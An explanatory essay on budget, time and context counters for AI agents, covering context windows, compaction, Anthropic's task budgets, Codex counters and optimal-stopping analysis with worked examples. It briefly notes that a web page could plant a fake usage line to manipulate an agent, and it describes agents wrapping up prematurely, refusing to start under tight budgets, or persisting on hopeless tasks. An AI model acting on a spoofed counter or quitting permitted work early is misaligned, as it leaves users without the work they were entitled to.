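# Budget, time and context counters as self-knowledge for AI agents

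## What an agent uses up and what it can tell about its own use

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and calls tools, such as a search engine or a command line. Each step uses up room in the model's input, computation that somebody pays for, and time. The model has no built-in way to measure any of these. Developers can add a counter, which is a running figure for tokens, context, time, tool calls or money that ordinary software writes into the text the model reads. An agent without a counter has to look the figure up with a tool or estimate it.

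### Tokens, windows and the agent loop

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes and that its provider bills for. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the usual rule of thumb that a token is about four characters or three-quarters of an English word. Models split text differently, so the same page can have a different token count in each. Many models also write reasoning tokens before they answer. These don't appear in the answer, but the user still pays for them.

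A model's context is the text it has before it at a given moment, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens that context can hold, including what the model is writing. According to *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, nearly everything counts toward the window: standing instructions, messages, tool definitions, tool results, images and the model's output. Newer Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and older ones have 200,000. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) distinguishes this architectural limit from the effective context window, an often much smaller limit past which the quality of a model's reasoning drops. An agent with half its window left may therefore have less than half of its useful room left.

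*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how an agent runs, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as the example. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, sends the model its instructions and the task. The model produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

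Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the model's interface is stateless, so the harness must resend all past actions, tool descriptions and instructions at every turn. The total number of tokens the model reads therefore grows with the square of the number of steps, while the context grows linearly. If a context starts at *C* tokens and each step adds *g*, then after *n* steps it holds *C* + *ng* tokens, and the model has read *nC* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2. Prompt caching reuses the computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, which, according to Bolin, makes the work of running the model roughly linear in the number of steps. The cached text still occupies the context window.

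A long enough task fills any context window. Compaction replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary so that the same agent can continue. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a set limit. With Claude, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the developer either requests a summary or sets a threshold at which the server writes one. In a context reset, the harness instead clears the context and starts a new agent from a written handoff. According to Anthropic's 2026 engineering post on long coding runs, compaction preserves continuity, while a reset gives a clean slate but works only if the handoff contains enough for the next agent to continue the work. A compaction threshold is a soft limit because the work can continue past it, but the end of the window is a hard limit. When a recent Claude model reaches it mid-reply, generation stops.

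### Five quantities in one run

"Usage" can mean at least five different things here:

- Context occupied: the size of the text now before the model.
- Tokens spent on the task: everything the model has read and written so far, counting a token again each time the model rereads it.
- Tool calls made.
- Wall-clock time elapsed.
- Money spent.

An invented run shows how much these can differ. An agent has to repair a faulty program. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool definitions and task, and each step adds 4,000 more, of which the model writes 1,000 and a tool returns 3,000. The operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, allows two hours and $5 and has set compaction at 170,000 tokens. The run uses the Claude Opus 5.5 prices in Anthropic's *Pricing*, which are $20 per million tokens for output, $5 for input written to the cache and $0.20 for input read from it. After 40 steps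 the context reaches 170,000 tokens, and the harness keeps the opening 10,000 and replaces the rest with a 4,000-token summary. The agent then starts a test suite that takes 45 minutes and prints very little.

| | After 40 steps | After compaction | After the slow test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context occupied | 170,000 tokens | 14,000 tokens | 15,000 tokens |
| Tokens spent | 3,560,000 | 3,734,000 | 3,748,200 |
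| Tool calls made | 40 | 40 | 41 |
| Time elapsed | 32 minutes | 33 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Money spent | $2.30 | $2.43 | $2.51 |

By step 40 the agent has used about 21 times as many tokens as its context holds. It wrote only 40,000 of them. The rest is input, nearly all of it the same history, which the model rereads from the cache at a twentieth of the normal price. If the harness didn't use the cache, the bill would be $14.88, but the context size, token count and number of tool calls would be the same.

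Compaction frees 156,000 tokens of context but adds 174,000 to the total tokens used, because the model must read the full context once more and then write the summary. This addition is easy to miss, even for someone outside the agent. AWS's *Compaction*, which documents the feature on Amazon's cloud, warns that the headline token counts exclude compaction, so a developer who tracks costs has to add up a separate list of entries. A counter based on the headline figures would be too low.

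The slow test has the opposite profile: it more than doubles the elapsed time for under ten cents and 1,000 tokens of context. (It could have cost more at another moment. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, so if the same test had come just before compaction, the next call would have had to put 170,000 tokens back into the cache, for about 85 cents instead of 5.)

An agent can also run up charges that aren't for tokens. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, and $0.08 per hour of running time for agents that it hosts. The number of hours doesn't predict the total bill either. Anthropic's price list includes a worked example of a one-hour coding session that costs $0.58. Its post on long coding runs describes several agents building a music program in about 4 hours, using $124 in tokens. That is roughly fifty times as much per hour, though the models differ and the price-list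 session is only an illustration.

### What the model can work out unaided

Some of what an agent uses up leaves traces in its context. A model can roughly judge the length of the text before it, though how accurately has to be measured. It can count tool calls more easily, since each one leaves a request and a result. In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) built agents that can edit their own context as if it were a file. One of these agents, while working on a geometry problem, kept a status note there that put its budget at 7 used out of 100. The model could in principle have counted the 7, but it couldn't have found the 100 by counting, because that was a cap the experimenters chose. Compaction can also lose the count, because it removes the calls themselves and leaves only what the summary records.

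A second kind of trace exists inside the model. Most language models receive a positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's place in the sequence. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) found that without this signal, a token's absolute position could still be approximated from the model's internal representations. A follow-up, *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023), found position information even in a model with random weights and random inputs, and more of it with more layers. The position information therefore seems to come from the architecture, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it, rather than from anything the model has learned about itself.

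I wouldn't lean on this much.

The 2022 experiments used models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Showing that a classifier can read position from a model's internals is also weaker evidence than showing that the model can report its position or act on it. Position tracks only one of the five quantities, context occupied. In the invented run, context occupied falls from 170,000 to 14,000 at compaction, while tokens spent go up.

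An agent could not work out other figures even if it read its context perfectly, because part of its use never appears there. On older Claude models, the server strips the reasoning from earlier turns after billing for it. A subagent, which is a second agent that the first one starts, works in its own context window. In the sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token summary. The main agent learns the subagent's token counts and duration only because the harness attaches them in a short note.

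Four further facts are missing from the context unless someone puts them there:

- The size of the window. This isn't even fixed for a given model: Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, an older page, lists budgets of 200,000, 500,000 and one million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on the customer's plan.
- The price. Anthropic halves it for work that can wait in a batch and adds 10% on most recent models if the customer wants the computation done in the United States. The text is identical in each case.
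- The operator's limit. The $5 and the two hours in the invented run are somebody's decision.
- The time between calls. A test that takes two seconds and one that takes 45 minutes can return the same words. The message about its surroundings that Codex gives the model, in the example that Bolin prints, contains the working directory and the type of command line, and no clock.

A model may have learned typical context window sizes or prices in training, but these describe models in general, and possibly older ones.

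### Remaining amount and remaining need

The remaining amount is how much of a resource is still available. If the limit and the use so far are known, a counter can show the remaining amount exactly by subtracting one from the other. The remaining need is how much of the resource the unfinished work will take. No counter can show this, because it depends on work not yet done.

After the slow test in the invented run, the agent has $2.49 and 42 minutes left, and 155,000 tokens of context before the next compaction. Whether that is enough depends on the test result. If the test passed, the agent has plenty of all three, because it needs only a minute or two to report. If the test failed, the agent must find the fault, fix it and run the 45-minute test again, and it doesn't have time for that, no matter how much money and context remain. Anthropic compared a model without a context counter to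 a contestant in "a cooking show without a clock". An agent with counters still has to estimate how much its remaining work will use, just as a cook with a clock has to judge how long the sauce will take.

Within a fixed budget, the remaining money or time only falls, but the remaining need can jump when the agent discovers a mistake. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, found something similar within single replies. They trained linear probes, which are very simple predictors, to estimate from a model's internal states how many tokens were still to come. On school maths problems, a probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 was off by about 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the predicted remainder rose by about 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", a common sign that it is about to correct itself.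 The prediction hardly changed at comparable points elsewhere.

This is the best evidence among these studies that a model carries some information about how much more it will need, though only in a narrow case. The replies ran to hundreds of tokens, not millions, and the researchers excluded any that didn't end on their own. Merzouk and colleagues concede that the probe may be responding to the word "Wait" rather than to the extra work ahead. Unlike the length of a reply, which depends mostly on the model, the length of an agent's task depends on files it hasn't opened and tests it hasn't run.

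### Three sources of information

An agent can get a figure for its resource use in three ways. The first is a counter that the harness or the provider's server writes into the context. The agent doesn't have to ask for this figure, but it is only as current as the last update and covers only the quantity the developer chose to count. A context counter would have shown the invented agent plenty of room even as it ran out of its two hours.

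The agent can also call a clock or a usage tool. An agent with a command line can usually check the system time. This uses a tool call and a few tokens, and the agent has to think of doing it. To work out elapsed time, the agent also needs the starting time, and if compaction has dropped that from the context, the clock reading is of little use.

A self-estimate is the agent's own judgement, made without reading the figure off a counter or clock. It is a fallback for judging how much of a resource is left, and usually a poor substitute for a figure that the harness could supply. How much more the task will need can only be estimated. A counter can improve that estimate, for example by showing that the last three repairs took 200,000 tokens each, but someone still has to judge whether the fourth will be similar.

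## How counters are placed in an agent's context

Most counters are plain text that the provider's server or the harness calculates and writes into the prompt. Their position matters because of prompt caching. A total that never changes can go at the top, but a figure that changes at every step would invalidate the cache for everything after it, so it belongs near the end.

### Anthropic's context awareness

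Anthropic introduced a simple context counter with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in autumn 2025 and called it context awareness. The server writes the size of the context window into the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that opens every request. After each tool call, it adds a line showing usage, which in Anthropic's example is 35,000 tokens used out of 200,000, with 165,000 remaining. Developers don't have to switch the feature on.

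The figure measures how much of the context window is occupied, so after 40 steps the agent in the invented run would read that it had used 170,000 tokens, although it had processed 3.56 million. The figure also updates only at tool calls, so a model that reasons at length between two calls is working from an outdated count.

The list of models with this feature grew and then shrank. Anthropic added Sonnet 4.6 to its documentation in June 2026 and Sonnet 5 by October. In the November version, it lists only the original two models and says that no others receive the lines. It gives no reason, so it may have withdrawn the feature from Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 or corrected a mistake. Anthropic has also deprecated Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms. None of its models with a one-million-token window now has context awareness.

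A developer can write a similar line for any model but can't copy the training. Anthropic says it trained the original two models to use these figures to keep working until the end of a task.

### Anthropic's task budgets

Anthropic offers a different counter, still in beta, for most of its newer models. The developer sets a token budget for one agentic turn. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the turn begins with a user message that contains no tool results, and it includes all the work Claude does in reply. A turn can take many requests, because the client (the developer's software) sends each tool result back in a new request. The server writes a countdown into the conversation and updates it as Claude reasons, calls tools, reads the results and writes its answer.

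Only the model receives the countdown. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the server's replies to the developer don't include the remaining budget, so a developer who wants to track usage has to add it up separately.

Anthropic's worked example is an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens that has to check a code repository for security problems:

| Request | Tokens the client sends | Tokens that count against the budget | Countdown afterwards |
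|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 20 | 5,000 (reasoning and a tool call) | 95,000 |
| 2 | About 7,800 | 6,800 (a 2,800-token tool result, then 4,000 of reasoning and a second call) | 88,200 |
| 3 | About 13,000 | 7,200 (a 1,200-token tool result, then a 6,000-token report) | 81,000 |

The client sends the first user message three times and Claude's first message twice, but each token counts only once toward the countdown. This is probably because the server doesn't store earlier requests, so it has to calculate the countdown from the conversation it has just received. Each message appears once in that conversation, no matter how often the client has sent it.

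The task budget therefore counts only new material, not all tokens used. In the invented run, the count would reach 160,000 after 40 steps, because in each step the model writes 1,000 tokens and a tool returns 3,000. The count would exclude the 3.35 million tokens that the model rereads from the cache, although they account for about 67 cents of the $2.30 bill.

Compaction removes messages, so a server that counts tokens from the conversation no longer counts the removed ones. If Anthropic's server does the compaction, it carries the earlier spending over. If the harness does it, the developer has to send a figure called `remaining`, which is the total budget minus the tokens in the removed messages. Suppose the invented agent has a task budget of 300,000 tokens, and the harness replaces 160,000 tokens of messages with a 4,000-token summary. The developer sends 140,000, and the server subtracts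 the summary to get 136,000. Without the developer's figure, the countdown would jump back up to 296,000. The developer has to send the same 140,000 with every later request until the next compaction.

Developers can also make the opposite mistake of lowering `remaining` after every request while still sending the full history, which counts the same tokens twice. In the security example, the client would pass 88,200 with the third request, the server would subtract all 19,000 tokens of history, and the countdown would end at 69,200 instead of 81,000. Anthropic warned in its June version that this makes Claude wrap up earlier than the budget allows.

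Changing the budget partway through a run also costs money. A developer might raise it because the user has asked for more, but the budget is part of the prompt, so the server can't reuse a cached beginning that contains the old value. In the invented run, a change just before compaction could cost about as much as letting the cache expire. Anthropic recommends setting the budget only once.

The server rejects budgets below 20,000 tokens, but even 20,000 can be far too little. Anthropic's June version gave the example of a coding task of several hours, for which Claude might refuse to start, cut the task down sharply or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic advises developers to run a representative set of tasks without a budget first, then start from the 99th percentile of the tasks' token use. The countdown then only subtracts from an estimate the developer made in advance from similar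 tasks.

A task budget is a soft limit, so Claude may exceed it to finish an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt than to complete. The enforced limit is `max_tokens`, a separate setting that cuts off the reply when the model reaches it. Anthropic suggests combining the two for a hard cap on cost, but `max_tokens` applies to each request separately. With a setting of 128,000, three requests could produce 384,000 tokens of output, and an agent can make hundreds of requests. To cap the whole run, the harness has to stop sending requests.

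As of November 2026, task budgets work with Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 families. Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 have neither this countdown nor context awareness. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doesn't support task budgets either.

### Counters in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI has built several counters into the harness of Codex. The first came with goals, which let a user set an objective that Codex pursues over many turns. According to *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, April 2026), the feature relies mainly on two prompts that the harness inserts at the end of a turn, one for continuing and one for when the budget runs out. The continuation prompt contains the elapsed time, tokens used, total budget and tokens remaining, according to *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026). The agent therefore gets updated figures between turns,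 but one turn can include many tool calls.

When the budget runs out, OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* has the agent stop substantive work, summarise its progress and any obstacles, and name the next useful step. Codex doesn't treat the goal as complete just because the budget has run out.

A second counter covers a main agent and all its subagents. *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes it based on OpenAI's code changes, while it was still in a test version. The harness keeps one shared token budget and subtracts from it whenever any agent finishes a response. It weights tokens so that the total follows cost more closely. In Vaughan's examples, an output token counts in full and an uncached input token counts for less.

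Each agent gets the remaining token balance with its first request and later only when the balance falls past a preset threshold, such as 65,536, 32,768, 16,384 and so on down to 512. An example message is "You have weighted 16384 tokens left in the shared session token budget." If the balance passes several thresholds between two requests, the agent gets one message with the latest figure.

OpenAI at first used a fixed interval, for example every 10,000 tokens. Halving thresholds, which trigger an update each time the remaining balance falls by half, make more sense for pacing. Until the last threshold has passed, the true balance between messages stays above roughly half of the last reported figure, except for tokens used by a response in progress. With a fixed 10,000-token interval, the agent's last reported figure might be close to 10,000 when only a few hundred tokens are left.

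The newest of these counters gives the model its remaining context capacity with each call. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.153.0*, reports that OpenAI released it in September 2026 as part of an experimental mode, which is off by default and limited to some paid ChatGPT accounts. The mode also includes a tool that lets the model open a fresh context window itself. Like a context reset, this discards the conversation without a summary, but any handoff must already be in a file or in the standing instructions. The model needs a capacity figure far more in this mode because it can respond to a full window by opening a new one.

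Google and the developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) don't appear to document an equivalent. Anyone can still add a counter for these models with a few lines of code in the harness, but the models may not have been trained with its format.

### Status blocks and clocks

A developer who controls the harness can add counters without the provider's help. The usual method is a status block, a few lines of figures that the harness adds after each tool response. Budget Tracker, a research design for search agents, uses such a block to show how many tool calls the agent has made and how many it has left.

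According to the documentation for *context-awareness*, a hobbyist plug-in by hesreallyhim, Claude Code displays the state of the context window to the user but not to Claude. The plug-in copies the percentage into the text that Claude reads, and adds the rate of use and a rough estimate of how many more tool calls will fit in the window. The estimate assumes that future calls will be about as large as past ones, so one long log file can make it wrong. It also doesn't measure how many calls the task still needs.

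Unlike a token budget, a time budget runs down whether or not the agent does anything. A harness can stamp each message with the time. An old timestamp stays true, and the model can compare two of them to work out how long a step took. To find the time left, it also needs to know the deadline and subtract. With a remaining-time prefix, such as "12 minutes left" at the start of a message, the model doesn't have to subtract, but the figure goes out of date immediately. If the next tool call takes ten minutes, the model has no newer figure until the harness writes one.

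The alternative is a gauge that the model reads on demand, such as the system clock. Codex seems to have one for goals. A tool definition posted by a user on CSDN, a Chinese developer site, describes a call that returns the tokens used, the elapsed time and the remaining token budget. If the definition is genuine, a Codex agent in the middle of a long turn could fetch these figures without waiting for the next continuation prompt.

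### ChronoState, a channel outside the prompt

In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tested a way to give a model the elapsed time without writing it in the prompt. They argue that the system can leave out prompt timestamps, a user's text can contradict them, a long context can bury them, and an attacker may be able to manipulate them if they appear among untrusted text. Token counters that arrive as text are also open to manipulation, because a web page could contain a line that looks just like a usage line.

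The researchers used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and left its original weights unchanged. They turned the elapsed time *τ*, in seconds, into 31 numbers: the sine and cosine of *τ*/*T* for fifteen values of *T* between two seconds and a week, and log(1 + *τ*). At 35 places in the model, small trained layers convert these numbers into a scale *γ* and a shift *β*, which change the model's internal state *h*:

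*h*′ = *h* + *α*(*γh* + *β*)

The gate *α* controls how strongly the time signal applies. It starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins. The researchers also trained small adapters, add-on weights for choosing answers. Altogether they trained about 0.3% of the system's parameters.

The test used four-option multiple-choice questions. A prompt might specify how long a stored result stays valid, and the correct action was to reuse the result within that period and refresh it afterward. Other questions covered background jobs, deadlines, usage quotas and idle sessions, or several of these at once.

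| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Trained model, true time through the hidden channel | 93.1% |
| Same model, hidden time set to zero | 55.1% |
| Same model, hidden time taken from another question | 33.2% |
| Model trained on timestamps in the prompt | 98.9% |
| Original model, timestamp in the prompt | 37.4% |
| Original model, no time given | 37.3% |

The hidden number clearly drives the model's answers. When Siavoshian and colleagues substituted a wrong time that matched a different available answer, the model gave that answer in about nine cases out of ten. The model depends completely on the outside clock, and they don't claim that it keeps track of time on its own. It also scored only 50.7% on questions about a quota alone, after training that combined quotas with other conditions every time.

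The case for using the hidden channel in an agent is weak. Training on ordinary timestamps worked better, a few lines of conventional code answer every question correctly, and the hidden channel requires access to the model's internals. The last two rows of the table may matter more, because they show that the original model did no better with a timestamp than without one. The model is small and far from current agents, but the result shows that a model can be given the right figure and not use it.

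### How an accurate counter can mislead

A counter may accurately track a limit that isn't the one that matters. The invented run used a model with a one-million-token window and a harness that compacts the context at 170,000 tokens. When compaction began, a window counter would correctly show 830,000 tokens remaining, even though the agent was about to lose most of its working notes. The same problem arises when a model's effective context window is smaller than its stated one.

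A new user message is supposed to reset Anthropic's task budget, but Anthropic acknowledges that the countdown still includes earlier turns while they remain in the context. Suppose Claude uses up a budget of 100,000 tokens and stops, and the user writes "Continue." The user has granted another 100,000 tokens, but the old turn fills the same amount of context. By Anthropic's description, the new countdown would start near zero, and an agent that relied on it would stop again almost immediately.

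Compaction and restarts can make a figure too high. Besides the jump to 296,000 described above, Vaughan notes that a resumed Codex session begins with a full shared budget, regardless of how much it used before the interruption, and that some older forms of compaction don't count against the budget. Summaries can also preserve a stale number. If the harness compacts just after a usage line showing 30,000 tokens remaining, and the summary repeats it, the agent may keep rationing tokens even though its window is now mostly empty. Codex reduces this risk for its shared budget by placing the reminder after the summary.

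When agents share a token budget, the remaining balance can also fall while an agent does nothing. An agent whose counter shows 16,384 tokens left may plan its final steps around them, only for four subagents to use them first. The figure was correct when the harness wrote it, but it showed the balance shared by all the agents.

The most consequential omission may be what happens at zero, which differs widely from one counter to the next:

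| Counter | What it counts | When the agent gets a new figure | At zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's context awareness | Context occupied | After each tool call | Generation stops, unless the harness compacts first |
| Anthropic's task budget | New tokens in one turn | Throughout the turn | Nothing stops the agent, which should finish by itself |
| Codex goal | Tokens and elapsed time | Between turns | The harness prompts the agent to wrap up |
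| Codex shared budget | Weighted tokens of all agents | At set thresholds | Each agent finishes its current response, then the harness ends its turn |

An agent that sees "5,000 tokens remaining" should therefore behave differently in each row. Under the Codex shared budget, it should save its work now, because it won't get another chance. If the harness will compact the context, the agent should write down whatever it needs and carry on. A usage line such as Anthropic's doesn't show which case applies.

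A developer can supply the missing information in the instructions. Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* warns that Claude may otherwise start to wrap up as it approaches the context limit, and offers a sample prompt for harnesses that compact the context. The prompt explains that compaction is automatic and that work can continue afterwards. It instructs Claude to save its progress before compaction and not to stop early because of the token budget. In a harness that doesn't compact, the same prompt will cause the agent to keep working until it runs out of context.

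## What pacing and sensible stopping require

A counter is useful only if it leads an agent to better decisions about what to do next and when to stop. Optimal-stopping theory, the branch of mathematics about when to stop searching and act, supplies a standard for those decisions. The agent should continue while the expected gain from the next step is worth more than the money, time and context the step would use, and it should keep enough of each to check its work and hand it over.

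### The stopping rule

The cost of a step includes the tokens, money and time it uses. Under a hard limit, it also includes whatever else the agent could have done with them. The gain is the expected improvement in the final result, which isn't the same as how complete the work already is. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, prove this for a harness that decides how many tools to give an agent. Let *V* be the expected value of the tools chosen so far, *V*′ the value with one more tool, *c* that tool's cost, and *λ* the price of a unit of cost. Adding the tool and then stopping beats stopping now when

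(*V*′ − *V*)/*c* ≥ *λ*

Knowing *V* exactly isn't enough to decide whether to take another step. Suppose an agent's work has an 80% chance of being complete, and another step would use resources worth five percentage points of that chance. The step is worth taking if it raises the chance to 95%, but not if it raises it to 82%.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives an example in which stopping now returns 1, stopping after one step returns 0, and stopping after two returns 2. Such an agent stops immediately and never gets the 2. Agents often face this pattern, because running a test uses tokens and repairs nothing, but the repair depends on what the test shows.

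The one-step rule can make an agent stop too early, but never too late. It is reliable if, once it favours stopping, it would keep doing so whatever happened next. Polishing a finished report probably meets this condition, since each pass tends to find less. Debugging doesn't, because a single log line can reveal the fault.

The fuller version of the rule comes from research on metareasoning, or how to decide what to think about. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's 1991 definition of the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence. When no computation has positive value, the agent should stop and act. This value is hard to calculate, so researchers have typically used short-sighted approximations, according to *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*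 (2013).

### A worked example

An agent has 60,000 tokens of context left and three unfinished subtasks. A test run takes 8,000 tokens and a written handoff takes 4,000. Finished work earns points only if the agent tests it and describes it in the handoff. Each subtask requires one of two equally likely amounts of tokens, and the agent learns which one applies only after using the smaller amount.

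| Subtask | Points | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a crash | 10 | 25,000 or 55,000 |
| Add an export function | 7 | 20,000 or 30,000 |
| Correct the error messages | 3 | 8,000 or 16,000 |

Under a hard limit, the run ends when the 60,000 tokens are gone. The agent has to reserve 12,000 for the test and the handoff, which leaves 48,000 for work. The expected score depends on where it starts:

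| First subtask | Best way to continue | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | After 25,000 tokens, try the export function, whether or not the crash is fixed | 8.5 |
| Export function | If it took 20,000, try the crash. If it took 30,000, correct the error messages | 11 |
| Error messages | Add the export function, which always fits | 10 |

The agent should start with the export function, even though the crash is worth more. Suppose the export function takes 20,000 tokens and the agent then spends 25,000 on the crash without fixing it. It has 3,000 tokens left for work, but fixing the crash would take another 30,000. Even the whole reserve wouldn't be enough, and spending it would forfeit the 7 points for the export function.

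Under a soft limit, the harness compacts the context when the 60,000 tokens run out, and the agent carries on. Tokens still cost money, so suppose the operator values 10,000 tokens at one point. All three subtasks are now worth doing, even if they use the higher number of tokens. The order still matters, because compaction in the middle of a subtask could remove details that the agent would have to look up again. The agent needs perhaps 4,000 tokens for notes before compaction, but the test and the handoff can wait, so it has 56,000 for work. It should start with the crash repair, which fits even if it takes 55,000. If it started with the export function, compaction would have an even chance of interrupting the crash repair.

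If the agent starts with the crash and hasn't fixed it after 25,000 tokens, it should give up on the crash under the hard limit but continue under the soft limit, where using another 30,000 tokens loses 3 points and earns 10.

To choose well, an agent needs to know both how much it has left and how much the remaining work will take. With the same 60,000 tokens and a hard limit, it should skip the crash if the repair is certain to take 55,000 tokens, but fix the crash if the repair is certain to take 18,000. Given the token requirements in the table, only the error messages fit if 30,000 tokens are left. With 67,000, the agent should start with the crash, and with 200,000, it can do everything in any order.

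### Calibrate-Then-Act

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether language models can weigh the benefit of more information against what they give up to get it. In the simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can guess a box, which ends the game, or check one first, which multiplies the eventual prize by a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1. If *γ* is 0.2 and one box has a 68% chance of containing the prize, guessing that box immediately earns 68% of the full prize on average, while checking first earns at most 20%.

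Ding and colleagues describe the optimal policy as guessing when the most likely box's probability exceeds *γ*, and otherwise checking that box. This is correct for two boxes but can be too cautious for three. If all three are equally likely and *γ* is 0.4, the policy is to check, which is worth about 0.27, but guessing immediately is worth 0.33. If the researchers scored models against the policy as stated, their figures for optimal play are only approximate.

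The experiment used 100 games played by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. When the prompt gave *γ* but not the probabilities, the model followed the policy in 23% of games. When the prompt also gave the probabilities, it followed the policy in 94%, and its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625. With its reasoning switched off, it reached only 20% even with the probabilities. Part of the improvement from adding the probabilities was to be expected, because the policy depends on them. Still, the model could do the calculation once it had them. The discount factor resembles a counter because it shows the agent how much delay reduces the reward, while the probabilities resemble estimates of remaining work, which no counter provides.

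The gains were much smaller on more realistic tasks. In one, the model chose between answering a factual question from memory and running a search that carried a penalty. The researchers asked the model how confident it was, corrected that figure using earlier results, and added it to the prompt. The average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

Another task involved reading data files whose format the agent had to guess or test. Ding and colleagues trained an agent with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, and it always ran a test before its first real attempt, whatever the penalty for testing. When they also gave the agent estimates of the likely format, it took the penalties into account, and its reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268. Confident but wrong estimates cut the reward to 0.203, compared with 0.251 for estimates that treated all formats as equally likely. A bad estimate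 of the remaining work could similarly be worse for an agent than treating the amount as unknown.

### Four errors

Premature wrap-up means ending or cutting short a task while enough resource remains to do it properly. Unused tokens don't prove that this has happened. If the agent in the worked example has only the crash left to fix and 15,000 tokens for work under a hard limit, it should stop. The case is borderline if it has only the error messages left and 12,000 tokens for work, which gives it an even chance of finishing. Stopping is then premature if half-finished edits would do no harm, but sensible if they would break the program.

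An agent overruns when it exceeds its limit, or when it uses up its reserve and the run ends before it has checked and delivered the work. Suppose an agent goes 3,000 tokens over an Anthropic task budget to finish updating a database. The budget is advisory, and stopping halfway might corrupt the data, so going over seems acceptable. An operator who meant the budget as a strict cap on spending would still count it as an overrun.

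An agent persists on a hopeless task when it continues even though no amount of work within its budget is likely to succeed. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), Cheng, Cai and colleagues removed essential tools from 1,036 tasks and asked nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. On average, the best model wrongly chose to continue 23.5% of the time and the worst 73.9%. These figures cover only judgements made before starting, so they may not predict how well an agent gives up later. Reporting that a task is hopeless is a sensible response, and *BAGEN* (2026) accordingly lets agents answer "impossible" when they estimate their budget. The case is borderline when a search tool has returned three useless results. A fourth query is reasonable if the tool may recover, but a twentieth probably isn't.

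Idling means using the remaining time or tokens on activity that the agent has no reason to expect will improve its work. For example, an agent might sleep until its hour is up or keep rewording a finished report. Waiting for the 45-minute test in the invented run is sensible if the agent can do nothing useful without the test result, but it is partly idling if the agent could write its handoff in the meantime.

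Counting errors isn't enough to compare agents, because some errors do much more harm than others. Feng and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the total loss equals the sum of what was at stake in each wrong decision. An agent that skips a 10-point repair it had the budget for does worse than one that wastes 5,000 tokens on rewording. A counter can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another, for example by preventing overruns but making the agent wrap up too early.

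### The argument for showing counters

The argument has three premises:

1. The best action depends on the remaining amount.
2. The agent can't reliably infer that amount.
3. The agent will respond to it well.

The worked example supports the premise that an agent's best action depends on how much of its budget remains. Researchers who model agents with budgets usually assume this. In *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), an agent's state is its history and the number of searches it has left. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) tracks tool calls and output tokens.

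Sometimes, however, the remaining budget doesn't affect when an agent should stop. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) considers an agent that pays for each attempt and keeps the best result. Suppose every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely and an attempt costs 0.02. If the best score so far is *v*, the expected improvement from another attempt is (1 − *v*)²/2, which equals the cost when *v* is 0.8. The agent should stop once its best score reaches 0.8, whether its remaining budget covers three more attempts or three hundred.

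An agent can also reduce its need to know the limit. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes contract algorithms, which need their total running time in advance, from interruptible algorithms, which can return a solution at any time. An agent that always keeps a tested, usable version of its work is close to interruptible, so it loses less work if it is cut off unexpectedly. To test whether the remaining amount matters, researchers could run the same tasks under several limits and find the best plan under each limit. If the same plan is best under all of them, a counter can't improve the choice of plan.

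The premise that an agent can't infer how much it has left is strongest for limits and prices that appear nowhere in its context. But the agent may be able to call a usage tool, or may not need an exact figure. In the worked example, an agent with 200,000 tokens left could be wrong by 50,000 and still choose correctly, but with 60,000 left, an error of 7,000 would lead it to start with the wrong subtask. One could test the premise by comparing agents' unaided estimates with the logs, then measuring how often the exact figure would have changed their choices.

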